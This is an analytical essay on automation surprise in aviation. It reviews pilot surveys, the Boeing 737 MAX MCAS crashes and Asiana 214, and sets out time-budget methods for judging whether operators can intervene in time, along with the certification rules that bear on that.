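So many pilots fail such tests that one might expect automation to surprise them often on airline flights, and the Australian Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998) at first seems to confirm this. The bureau sent 5,023 questionnaires to airlines in the Asia-Pacific region and received 1,268 back (25 per cent). Of the pilots in its analysis, 61 per cent agreed that with automation "there are still some things that take me by surprise".

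Airbus pilots agreed more often than Boeing pilots (68 versus 55 per cent among captains, and 73 versus 65 per cent among first officers). The Boeing pilots had more hours on their aircraft, which may account for some of the difference. Far fewer pilots, 15 per cent, agreed that the system sometimes failed to capture an altitude as they expected.

The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation concluded that there was an "unacceptably high degree" of automation surprise. But its question, like those in Wiener's surveys, measured whether pilots agreed with a statement, not how often they were surprised.

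*Automation surprise*, by de Boer and Hurts, gives better figures from a survey of 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands. It estimates that each pilot had about three surprises a year. De Boer and Dekker give more detail on the same survey. The researchers prompted pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" In 90 per cent of cases, the surprise did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one case led to damage. From this, the researchers estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

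The median pilot in the survey flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one in every hundred flights. This rate is approximate because it relies on pilots' memories, and they may have forgotten the harmless surprises.

The low rate in service and the poor results in the simulator are compatible. Sarter and Woods filled an hour with situations that a pilot may not meet for months. Besides, pilots who have no particular expectation are not surprised when the automation changes modes, and the Dutch survey, like Wiener's, misses wrong predictions that pilots did not notice. According to Woods and Sarter, pilots' expertise also makes up for much of the automation's clumsiness. Airlines and crews develop workarounds and avoid some features. One training manager told them, "Well, we don't use those features or capabilities."

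Some surprises don't involve a mode that the pilot should have foreseen. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) includes US incident reports in which the automation alerted pilots to an anomaly or just disconnected. Even a pilot who knew the modes perfectly could not predict a sensor failure.

Aircraft and training have changed too much for the counts from 1993 to serve as rates for today's pilots. Those counts depend on details of the 737-300, such as the 64 knots at which its autothrottle releases the levers, and on pilots who were fairly new to glass cockpits. By contrast, the captains in Mauro's study averaged more than 9,000 hours in automated aircraft. De Boer and Dekker mention that training for the Airbus A350 now starts with manual flight and adds automation in stages. Their figures and Mauro's are from 2017 and are also becoming dated. But the difficulty outlasted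 the early years of the glass cockpit, when inexperience was an easy explanation. In 2017, about half the pilots still could not fully explain an altitude capture.

### Knowledge, displays or ordinary work?

Researchers disagree about why pilots are surprised. De Boer and Dekker compare two explanations. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that pilots come to trust the automation too much and stop paying enough attention to it. Rankin, Woltjer and Field argue that pilots constantly fit what they see to what they expect, and are surprised when the two no longer match. On this view, surprises are a normal part of work in which information is ambiguous and goals conflict. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, calls the two approaches fundamentally divergent. The first leads to remedies meant to make pilots less complacent, and the second to remedies meant to prepare them for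 situations that don't make sense.

De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to decide between them, and found that all three of their tests favoured the second explanation:

- **Trust.** If surprises come from too much trust, a surprise should reduce it considerably. Of 180 pilots who described one, 59 per cent said their trust had not changed.
- **Discovery.** Complacent pilots should need a warning or a colleague to alert them. But 89 per cent had noticed the problem themselves.
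- **Cause.** Pilots named too much trust in 38 cases and a lack of situational awareness in 25. They blamed a malfunction in 63 per cent of the events.

The third test is the weakest. De Boer and Dekker count the supposed malfunctions as a lack of understanding, because aircraft systems are so reliable that the ones involved were probably working in most cases. That may be right, but the pilots did not make this diagnosis themselves. The percentages also seem to have different bases. The paper gives the 38 cases of too much trust as 12 per cent, which is their share of all 315 causes named. The 63 per cent for malfunctions can only be a share of the 180 events, and on that basis the 38 cases come to 21 per cent. Lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems is given as 19 per cent. If this is also a share of events, pilots named it about as often as too much trust.

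The test of discovery is also flawed, because a pilot who has stopped paying attention can still notice, late and without help, that the aircraft is turning the wrong way. The survey is therefore evidence against complacency as the only explanation, but it does not rule out that inattention plays a part.

Others put more weight on pilots' knowledge. In his slides, Mumaw writes that pilots learn a limited set of procedures but have no model of the system that would let them reason about what it will do. He blames courses that teach how to operate the automation but neglect why and when. Airlines expect pilots to learn the rest on the job, where they have no teacher and get little feedback on what the system is doing. Poor displays therefore contribute to the lack of knowledge, because pilots can hardly learn the rules behind a mode change that the cockpit barely shows them. The Commercial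 Aviation Safety Team, which de Boer and Dekker quote, thought that training could be better but had not been able to eliminate such errors.

Woods and Sarter collected replies from designers who defended their systems, including that the system had "performed as designed" and that it was logical to the people who built it. Both may be true even when an autothrottle pushes the levers forward during an aborted takeoff. Woods and Sarter attribute surprises to breakdowns in coordination between people and machines, rather than to human error or too much automation. This explanation avoids blaming either side, but it is so broad that almost any surprise would fit.

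The individual cases are more informative because they have different causes. Some 737 pilots didn't know about the 64 knots. Three pilots knew about the autothrottle but remembered it only when asked. Some pilots overlooked a failure that the display signalled by removing the glideslope indicator, which Sarter and Woods considered a poor way to attract attention.

A late change of runway can combine all of these. The pilot has to know that the change may leave a gap in the route, and little in the cockpit helps the pilot find out why the aircraft isn't joining the approach. Late runway changes are also ordinary events. The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation asked pilots when they had found it difficult to follow a controller's instruction in an automated aircraft, and runway changes were the most common answer, at 27 per cent. One 747-400 pilot had four on a single arrival into London, the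 last after the aircraft had captured both the localizer and the glideslope.

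## Why does the question matter more as automation gains authority and autonomy?

The Dutch survey found that most automation surprises do no harm. The pilot notices an odd turn or a missed level-off and corrects it. When correction is that easy, an operator can manage without much foresight. Foresight matters more when the automation starts more actions by itself and each one is harder to reverse.

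### The argument

More autonomous automation makes more changes that nobody has just commanded. Pilots who press a button expect a result and look for it, but they have no such reason to look when the automation changes mode on its own.

The more authority automation has, the more harm each wrong action can do. If pilots can disconnect an autopilot with a thumb switch, it does harm only until they press the switch. Automation that can move a large control surface, or keep acting against the pilot's opposing input, does more harm in the same few seconds, and the pilot then has to undo its effects as well as stop it.

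Suppose the automation takes *n* harmful actions a year that nobody has just commanded. Once an action has begun, the operator has a chance *r* of correcting it, and each uncorrected action does an amount of harm *L*. If the operator foresees a share *f* of the actions early enough to prevent them, foresight reduces the yearly harm by *n* × *f* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. Autonomy tends to raise *n*, while authority raises *L* and lowers *r*.

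With ten such actions a year, half of them foreseen and a 99 per cent chance of correcting each unforeseen one, foresight prevents one loss every 20 years. If the chance of correction falls to 50 per cent, foresight prevents two and a half losses a year, or 50 times as many. But *f* depends on the design. If the automation acts rarely, and on conditions the operator can't see, few operators will foresee the action, however valuable foresight would be.

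The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low authority** | An autopilot holding the heading the pilot set | Altitude capture, which takes over by itself but which the pilot can disconnect |
| **High authority** | An interlock that refuses reverse thrust until the aircraft is on the ground | A system that moves the tail surface by itself and resumes after the pilot has opposed it |

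Heading hold is easy to predict because it keeps doing what it is already doing. Altitude capture is harder to predict, but a pilot who gets it wrong can usually take over. The interlock can override the pilot completely, for example if it fails to register a landing on a slippery runway, but it follows one fixed rule that pilots can learn in advance. When automation has both high authority and high autonomy, the operator has to foresee an action that nobody commanded, and failing to foresee it has the most serious consequences.

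### "Wrong, strong, and silent"

Sidney Dekker and David Woods named this combination in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (*Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, 2024). Automation is wrong when it misreads its situation, perhaps because of a bad sensor, and does something suited to a different one. It is strong when it has the authority and autonomy to act on that misreading, and silent when it gives the people in charge little sign of what it is doing.

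Dekker and Woods use Wiener's questions to define observability. Automation is observable to the extent that its operators can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. A cockpit that displays every active mode would meet only the first part of this standard, since pilots also need to see how the automation has assessed the situation. If they can't, they have to infer any error in that assessment from the aircraft's behaviour, and by then a strong system has already acted.

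### Levels of automation

Engineers often describe the division of work between people and machines as a scale. Thomas Sheridan, an emeritus professor of engineering and psychology at MIT, gives a nine-level version in *Automation as alien* (2014). The computer offers no help at level 1, suggests or ranks options at levels 2 and 3, and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking, and the levels differ in whether it informs the human. At level 9 it ignores the human.

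At level 6, the computer gives the human a limited time to veto an action and then carries it out. Unlike at level 5, an operator who does nothing has in effect agreed. A level 6 system has to announce what it will do next, which answers Wiener's question, but the announcement is useful only if the operator has time to act on it. If the system allows ten seconds and the operator needs twelve to notice the message, understand it and reach the switch, the operator cannot veto the action in time.

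Sheridan doubts that air traffic controllers will always have time to respond if automation watches for collisions and alerts them only when one threatens. The controller would have to drop an unrelated task, understand the situation, decide what to do and contact the aircraft. He also warns that people may take much longer than system designers expect to work out what has gone wrong and regain control.

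The scale ranks automation by who decides and who is informed. It doesn't account for how much damage an action can do or whether anyone can undo it, so Barshi's coffee maker, once someone has set its timer, would rank about as high as a system that can push an aircraft's nose down.

### One sensor and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had such a system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It adjusted the horizontal stabilizer, the movable tail surface that sets the aircraft's trim. It was meant to improve the aircraft's handling in manual flight at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). MCAS could act only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack then exceeded a threshold, it moved the stabilizer to lower the nose.

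The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but it would act again five seconds after they released the switches if the sensor still showed a high angle. The designers assumed that pilots would use the switches to bring the aircraft completely back into trim.

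Two other features made MCAS hard to oppose. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabilizer from trimming nose-down. Boeing disabled this cutout while MCAS was active, because the system had to work when the pilot was pulling. A pilot who relied on experience of the older aircraft would therefore have wrongly expected pulling back to stop the trim. MCAS also trimmed at the faster of the motor's two rates, while the pilots' switches used the slower one when the flaps were up, so reversing an MCAS command took longer than the command itself.

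Crews had few signs that MCAS was active. The trim wheels beside the pilots' seats turn whenever the stabilizer moves, but other automatic functions also turn them, including one that often operates during a normal climb. Boeing had intended every MAX to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the software displayed the alert only if the airline had bought an optional indicator, which about 20 per cent of airlines had.

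### Lion Air, October 2018

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The new sensor read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran throughout the next flight, to Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose until the crew switched off the electric trim with two cutout switches. The crew landed safely and reported several faults, but did not mention that the stick shaker had run or that they had used the cutout switches.

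Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. Neither the flight manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway. Just under two minutes after takeoff, the flaps were fully up. The stabilizer then trimmed nose-down for about ten seconds, from 6.1 units to 3.8 (lower numbers mean more nose-down). The captain called for the flaps again, and extending them removed one of the conditions MCAS needed to activate.

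Less than three minutes later the crew retracted the flaps again, and MCAS resumed as soon as they were up. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the flaps. A crew who knew that MCAS worked only with the flaps up could have predicted this and left them extended.

Over the next five minutes, MCAS commanded nose-down trim 21 times, about once every 16 seconds, and the crew countered it each time. For much of this time the first officer was looking for and reading a checklist on unreliable airspeed and answering the controller. The captain may well have learned when to expect the trim without knowing its cause. He then asked the first officer to take over, apparently without describing what he had been countering.

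The first officer used the trim switches much less. Starting shortly after the handover, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and he trimmed nose-up for 10. The stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 0.3, close to its limit. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after he took control, killing all 189 people on board.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators told the victims' families that MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor.

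### Ethiopian Airlines, March 2019

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) says that Boeing gave all MAX operators information about MCAS four months before the second accident. In that accident, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. Moments after liftoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. The table follows the chronology in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), with times in minutes and seconds from the first MCAS command.

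| Time | Event | Stabilizer (units) |
|---|---|---|
| −1:16 | The left sensor's reading departs from the right one's | |
| 0:00 | With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 0:14 | The captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 0:22 | MCAS trims again; from 0:28 the captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | Back to 2.3 |
| 0:38 | The crew probably switches off the electric trim | 2.3 |
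| 0:43 | MCAS commands nose-down trim a third time | No movement |
| 1:47 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and soon reports that it isn't working | |
| 3:11 | The electric trim is on again; the crew makes two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 3:21 | MCAS trims nose-down for about 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 3:44 | The recording ends | |

The first officer suggested the cutout switches, and the crew seems to have used them within 38 seconds of the first command. This prevented further nose-down trim but did not reverse the trim MCAS had already applied. The stabilizer was at 2.3 units, compared with 5.6 at takeoff. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds to hold the nose up, while the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed. At such speeds, air loads can make the manual trim wheel very hard to turn.

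When the electric trim came back on, the crew had about ten seconds before MCAS acted again. Pilots who expected this could have held the trim switch until the aircraft was in trim and then cut the power again. The crew made only two short inputs, and MCAS acted about five seconds after they released the switch. The crash killed all 157 people on board. The recording does not show whether the crew expected MCAS to act again.

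Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have known. Ethiopia's bureau criticised the lack of MCAS documentation for flight crews, but the NTSB called this criticism misleading because of the information Boeing had sent. The two also disagree about the sensor. The NTSB found that its vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird, and complained that the bureau had left this evidence out of its final report.

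### Asiana 214

In July 2013, the crew of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco missed a mode change in an ordinary autothrottle that they used on every flight. According to the accident report, which Sheridan quotes, the pilot flying selected flight level change to descend faster, but the automation began to climb because the aircraft was below the altitude set on the panel.

The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The aircraft descended and then lost speed. At 100 feet the crew tried to abandon the landing, but it was too late, and the aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway.

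This case only partly fits the argument, because the autothrottle had little authority at that point and the pilots could have pushed the levers forward at any time. It did harm because it had stopped doing something they relied on. Low authority protects operators only if they notice in time that something needs correcting, and near the ground they may have almost no time to notice.

The pilots had learned about autothrottle modes in training, and the mode was displayed. Sheridan sees more training as one answer, but he also asks whether a system can have so many modes that busy operators cannot keep track of them.

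### Would a second sensor have been enough?

One objection is that we can learn little about autonomy or authority from the MAX accidents. On this view, Boeing made an ordinary design mistake by letting a critical function depend on one sensor, and comparing the two sensors would have fixed it.

The alert that most airlines didn't have was designed to appear when the readings differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. On both flights, the readings differed by more than that for over a minute in the air before MCAS first acted. If the same test had been able to block MCAS, it would almost certainly have prevented both crashes, whatever the pilots knew or predicted.

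But the same faulty readings also reached devices with less authority. The stick shaker vibrated for nearly the whole of both flights, which must have been distracting, but it could not move the stabilizer. On 28 October, after the crew stopped MCAS from controlling the trim, they flew on to Jakarta with the bad sensor still in place and the shaker still running. The sensor's faulty readings were so dangerous because MCAS could move the stabilizer in response to them.

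Boeing's remedy also went beyond redundancy. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high-angle-of-attack event, and never acts so strongly that the pilots can't overcome it with the column. With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but may not be able to determine which one is right. It then has to switch the function off, and the pilots need to know that it is off. A second sensor would not have helped the crew of Asiana 214, where the autothrottle worked as designed.

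The crew of the 28 October flight knew no more about MCAS than the crew that died the next day, but they survived because they found a way to stop it. Directability clearly matters a great deal, perhaps more than prediction, since operators who can always stop a machine and reverse its effects have less need to foresee what it will do. The Ethiopian crew, however, found the right switches and still could not recover, because stopping the trim was enough only while the aircraft was close to being in trim.

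### Strong automation also prevents accidents

Automation with high authority may also save an aircraft that its pilots would have lost. Boeing meant MCAS itself to help pilots at high angles of attack. Sheridan thinks, much as the FAA does in its design standard, that automation should take control when a person must act within a well-defined time, at least to give the person time to recover. He asks whether designers can define such situations well enough, and how long the machine should wait.

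If a protection prevents nine crashes and causes one, removing it would make flying more dangerous, which is a good argument against limiting automation's authority everywhere. But the crash it causes still matters, and that is where the pilots' ability to anticipate the automation could help. The Swift Aire crash, which began when an automatic system wrongly feathered a propeller, is an example.

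If a protection system has to respond within half a second, the pilot has no time to predict each action and must already know when the system will act and what it will do if its sensors are wrong. Pilots could have learned in a classroom that retracting the flaps with a faulty angle-of-attack reading could start MCAS, and the Lion Air crew had nearly two minutes of stick shaker in which to apply that knowledge.

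### What counts as an automation failure?

The Lion Air sensor gave false readings, but MCAS processed them as its designers had intended. Whether the automation failed depends on the definition of failure. In the narrow sense, automation fails when a component breaks or software departs from its specification. In the broader sense, it fails whenever it does the wrong thing for the situation, even if every part works as specified. Asiana 214 had no failure in the narrow sense. Designers could say that its autothrottle performed as designed, as they had told Woods and Sarter about other systems.

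An engineer who has to find and replace a faulty part needs the narrow definition. It also makes failures easier to count, because testing a sensor is easier than deciding what the automation should have done. But it attributes everything else to the operator, as de Boer and Dekker did with the malfunctions that pilots reported. The broad definition corrects that, but it can count almost any bad outcome involving a computer as the computer's failure, even when the pilot gave it the wrong instruction.

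Sheridan sees the same difficulty in assigning responsibility. People can usually detect a hardware failure and blame the automation or its makers. More often, he writes, the case is unclear because it involves unusual weather or traffic, software that may not have been designed for exactly what happened, and a slight misunderstanding of what information the automation had or what it was doing. He wants developers to have a policy that clearly allocates authority and responsibility.

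The dispute over the Ethiopian report is partly about this. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the probable cause, which begins with "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS. The software, not a pilot, commanded them, following a rule that Boeing had written.

In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked in safety at Delta and Airbus, says the investigators should have explored more fully why the crew "failed to take meaningful action". Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* makes a similar complaint.

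Lauber's phrase is harsh for a crew who seem to have used the cutout switches within 38 seconds, but his question is fair and does not require blaming them. To answer it, investigators would have to establish what the pilots expected when they restored the electric trim, and whether they could have known from the cockpit or their training that MCAS would act again within seconds.

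## How much time does the operator have, and how much is needed?

When the Ethiopian crew switched the electric trim back on, they had about ten seconds before MCAS moved the stabilizer again. Whether that was enough depends on how long a crew needs to notice what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah (2025) want designers and regulators to directly compare the time available with the time needed.

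### The time budget

The comparison starts from a trigger, the event that calls for intervention. The available operational time window (AOTW) is the time from the trigger to the hazard, such as a collision. The time on procedure (ToP) runs from the same trigger until the intervention has taken effect. It is the sum of:

- detection time, in which the operator notices the situation, makes sense of it and decides what to do;
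- reaction time, in which the operator carries out the decision;
- machine response time, such as the time a car takes to slow down once the driver brakes.

The window minus the time on procedure is the buffer. If the buffer is negative, the operator's response comes too late, even if it is the right one. The probability of failure to complete (PFtC) is the probability that this happens:

PFtC = P(ToP > AOTW) = P(AOTW − ToP < 0)

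Sherry and Bashatah would accept a PFtC below 0.1 per cent, or one late response in a thousand, but they don't explain why they chose it. How safe that is depends on how often operators have to intervene. If they have to do so once in a thousand flights, a PFtC of 0.1 per cent means one late response in a million flights.

Operators may have to intervene because they see the automation doing something inappropriate. Sherry and Bashatah give the example of a Tesla in Full Self-Driving mode that failed to merge where two lanes became one, and headed for the car on its right. In other cases the automation hands over control. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, at night in a storm over the ocean, ice intermittently blocked the airspeed sensors, the readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. A handover alerts the operator that something has happened, but the operator may not know what. Sherry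 and Bashatah warn that the time on procedure can be very long in some of these cases.

"Time-based design" is a convenient description of this approach, not an established name for it. Nuclear engineers similarly compare "time required" with "time available". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has funded research on how to determine the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. In another analysis published by the NRC, engineers used a computer model of a pressurized water reactor to find the latest time at which operators could take certain actions by hand, such as starting the auxiliary feedwater system, and still meet the safety criteria. The operators needed less time than that, and the engineers counted the difference as additional available time, which corresponds to the buffer.

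### Why both times vary

The time an operator has depends on the vehicle and its surroundings. A driver has less time at 60 miles an hour than at 30, and less in fog than on a clear day. The time needed to carry out a procedure varies with the operator's skill, how familiar the task is and how clearly the equipment indicates what to do.

Bashatah, Sherry and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs) Using Model-Based Systems Engineering Diagrams*, quantify the last two factors. They assign each action a minimum, a most likely and a maximum time, depending on how often the operator performs it and how good the cue for it is. The best cue is within the operator's field of view, stands out from its surroundings and has a label whose meaning matches the action. The table gives the average times calculated from their figures, which appear to be in seconds.

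| How often the operator performs the action | Clear cue, matching label | Clear cue, label doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Once a month | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Once every six months | 0.5 | 22 |
| Once a year or less | 0.5 | 157 |

The label's wording hardly matters for an everyday action, because the operator already knows what to do. But when an action comes up once a year, a poor label delays the operator by more than two and a half minutes on average. These values are inputs to a model, and I don't expect them to hold in every cockpit. The pattern does fit the Boeing 737 simulator study, in which pilots managed the routine tasks but had trouble with rare situations.

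To estimate the PFtC, Bashatah and colleagues simulate the procedure many times. In each run, the computer draws a time for every action, adds up the operators' times and compares the total with a window that it also draws at random. In one of their examples, the procedure took too long in 23 per cent of the runs. The designer would then change the procedure, the controls or the display and run the simulation again. (In this version the time on procedure covers only the operators' actions, so PFtC figures are comparable only if both analyses treat the machine's response time in the same way.)

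Simulation is useful because tests with real pilots are too small to show that failures are rare. According to *A Model-Based Approach for the Qualification of Standard Operating Procedures*, airlines adapt the manufacturer's procedures to their own policies and may test the result with only a small sample of pilots. Suppose 20 pilots try a procedure once each and all finish in time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the true PFtC could still be almost 14 per cent. To show that it is below 0.1 per cent, about 3,000 trials in a row would have to succeed.

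A simulation can cover thousands of cases, but its result is only as accurate as the times entered into it. It also leaves out whatever the designers did not think of, such as a pilot who misunderstands the problem and starts the wrong procedure.

Some procedures take so long that a crew can carry out every step correctly and still run out of time. Bashatah and colleagues cite Swissair flight 111, whose crew reported smoke in the cockpit in 1998. The aircraft crashed into the sea sixteen minutes later, killing all 229 people on board. Procedures for smoke and fire require the crew to look for the source, remove the smoke, communicate, and decide when to divert and land.

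### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the window averages 12 seconds with a standard deviation of 3, and the time on procedure averages 8 seconds with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that both times are normally distributed and independent.

On average, the operator finishes 4 seconds early. The standard deviation of this buffer is the square root of 3² + 2², or about 3.6 seconds, so the average is only 1.1 standard deviations above zero. The operator would therefore be late in about 13 per cent of cases (the PFtC), a risk that a designer who compared only the averages would miss.

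If the operator anticipates what the automation will do, most of the detection is complete before the trigger, and the average time on procedure falls from 8 seconds to 4. The table shows this effect and two further cases.

| Case | Average ToP | PFtC |
|---|---|---|
| No anticipation | 8 seconds | 13% |
| Anticipation saves 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 1.3% |
| The same, with an operator who always takes exactly 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.4% |
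| What it would take to meet the 0.1% criterion | 0.9 seconds | 0.1% |

Anticipation prevents nine out of ten late responses, but the PFtC is still 13 times the criterion. Even a perfectly consistent operator would not meet the criterion, because the time window varies and is sometimes shorter than 4 seconds.

Meeting the criterion through faster responses alone would require an average response time of 0.9 seconds. An operator who waits for the trigger cannot achieve that if the machine takes 2 seconds to respond. The operator would have to act before the trigger, for example by changing the mode in advance. Otherwise, the designer has to make the machine respond faster or give the operator a longer window.

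The assumptions probably make these results too favourable. Response times often have a long tail of very slow cases, which a normal distribution leaves out. The two times may also not be independent. Bad weather, for example, can both shorten the window and slow the operator. With a correlation of −0.5, the PFtC would be 18 per cent without anticipation and 3.3 per cent with it.

### What aircraft certification assumes

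The US rule on autopilots, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, assumes that a pilot begins to correct a malfunction "within a reasonable period of time" but does not specify how long that is. The FAA's advisory circulars, which describe acceptable ways to comply with the rule, give specific times.

Sherry and Bashatah trace the best-known number, three seconds, to the FAA's July 1968 circular, *Automatic Pilot System Approval*. But the FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965) has the same wording. By 1965, the agency already considered three seconds acceptable based on past certification programmes, so the assumption is older still.

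Both circulars describe tests in which someone introduces a fault into the autopilot. In a climb, cruise or descent, the test pilot must wait three seconds before correcting it. The wait is one second in turns and on low approaches, and there may be no wait on the lowest part of an approach. The aircraft must stay within speed and structural load limits, and the pilot must be able to recover without dangerous manoeuvres.

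The starting point for these seconds has changed. In earlier programmes, engineers used instruments such as accelerometers to measure the delay from the moment the aircraft responded to the fault. The FAA noted in 1965 that pilots in normal service have no such instruments. They notice a malfunction when the aircraft leaves its path, the controls move abnormally or a warning goes off. The agency therefore started the three seconds when the pilot became aware of the fault. This made the test harder to pass, because the fault had longer to act. It also made the test depend on how quickly the test pilot noticed the fault, and the circular does not specify that time.

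According to Sherry and Bashatah, the current times for recognising a fault come from a 2014 circular and are three seconds in climb, cruise, descent and holding, one second in manoeuvres and on approach, and no delay in the last phase of landing. They also cite the FAA's flight test guide, which they say assumes pilots need one second to detect a fault and three to react. "Three seconds" can therefore mean detection time in one document and reaction time in another.

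The original justification for the delays has also weakened. In 1965 and 1968, the FAA considered them reasonable because airline procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and its autopilot at all times. Sherry and Bashatah, who credit Immanuel Barshi with the point, doubt that pilots still watch the automation so closely now that it is more reliable and cockpits have better alerts. Wiener had the same doubt about dependable equipment in 1985.

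They also object that test pilots are a poor guide to airline pilots, because a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and what to do about it, while a pilot on an ordinary flight expects none. The old FAA circulars partly addressed this by allowing the pilot in approach tests to know the purpose of the flight but not when the fault would occur. But a pilot who expects a fault within the next few minutes will still watch the instruments closely.

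For comparison, Sherry and Bashatah plot distributions of airline pilots' recognition and reaction times for stalls and wind shear, using data from *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013). Casner and colleagues found that pilots responded well and similarly when an event unfolded as it did in training, but less well and far less uniformly when it came as a surprise. A single figure of three seconds can't represent that spread, and the slowest pilots matter most for the PFtC.

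The FAA meant the three seconds as a minimum delay that the aircraft must tolerate, not as a forecast of how fast every pilot will respond. Three seconds may be enough for a sudden autopilot fault that jerks the aircraft off its path, because the pilot can feel it. The figure is much less convincing for a silent mode change, when the aircraft may fly normally for a while and the only sign is a new label.

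At least one rule for cars allows more time. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, gives drivers at least ten seconds to take over after the system prompts them. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a planned handover, unlike an autopilot fault, can begin well before the hazard. But the ten seconds also allow for the possibility that drivers have stopped watching the road.

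### What changed after the 737 MAX

In January 2020, an expert panel appointed by the US Transportation Department criticised the decades-old assumptions about pilot behaviour used to certify the 737 MAX, as Claims Journal (2020) reported. In *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the FAA had already told manufacturers to check such assumptions, at least for autopilots and related systems. Under this guidance, manufacturers should identify failures for which pilots need to check the assumptions about recognition and mitigation, and may have to confirm the severity of a failure in a simulator or in flight.

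Congress went further in December 2020. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the FAA may not certify a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has shown that it used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. Manufacturers must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and take account of the consensus among human factors experts.

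But this ban takes effect only after further regulations are published, and the law sets no date for it. Congress did set a date for a related requirement in the same chapter. Since 27 December 2022, new airliner designs have needed an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew set priorities, unless the designs were submitted before 27 December 2020. Better alerts may shorten detection time, but they can't guarantee that the crew has enough time overall.

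The FAA aimed to issue revised guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. It is unclear whether it did so. The agency's website still lists the 2014 circular, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2*, as active.

Manufacturers have also worked on the problem. In 2023, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) published a review of the recommendations that followed the MAX accidents. Its twelve topics included pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots. In December 2025, GAMA published a method for selecting representative pilots for certification tests, listed on the page of its *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*. Such a method could answer part of the objection about test pilots, but it would not make the fault unexpected, because even an ordinary airline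 pilot knows that something is likely to happen in a certification test.

Sherry and Bashatah's proposal is stricter than the law. For each hazard, a manufacturer would establish the shortest, most likely and longest windows, then show over a range of scenarios that the PFtC is below the threshold. The law calls for realistic assumptions but sets no acceptable share of late responses. A manufacturer could perhaps comply by using a realistic average, which in the worked example would hide a 13 per cent failure rate.

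### When there is no time to intervene

Sherry and Bashatah also applied the time budget to 48 road accidents, using the US road safety agency's crash investigation records. Only 35 accidents had usable data, including 10 of the 14 rear-end collisions. In three of those ten, the driver could have avoided the collision by braking harder. In the other seven, the researchers judged intervention impossible because the car would have had to decelerate at more than 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity.

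A car travelling at 60 miles an hour and braking at 0.7 g needs about 172 feet to stop. If a stationary car comes into view 250 feet ahead, the driver has 0.9 seconds to notice it and brake. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds would need to brake at about 1 g to stop in time. At 45 miles an hour, braking at 0.7 g would leave the driver 2.3 seconds. Slowing down by a quarter more than doubles the time to notice the car and brake, which may do more for safety than training drivers to respond faster.

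The figure of seven out of ten needs some caution because ten cases are very few, and a limit on deceleration doesn't show that a driver could not have steered around the obstacle. The paper itself lists changing lanes as an alternative to braking. Its example of a rear-end collision is also a doubtful guide to cars that drive themselves, because the only automation listed is a forward collision warning, which alerts a driver who is still driving the car.

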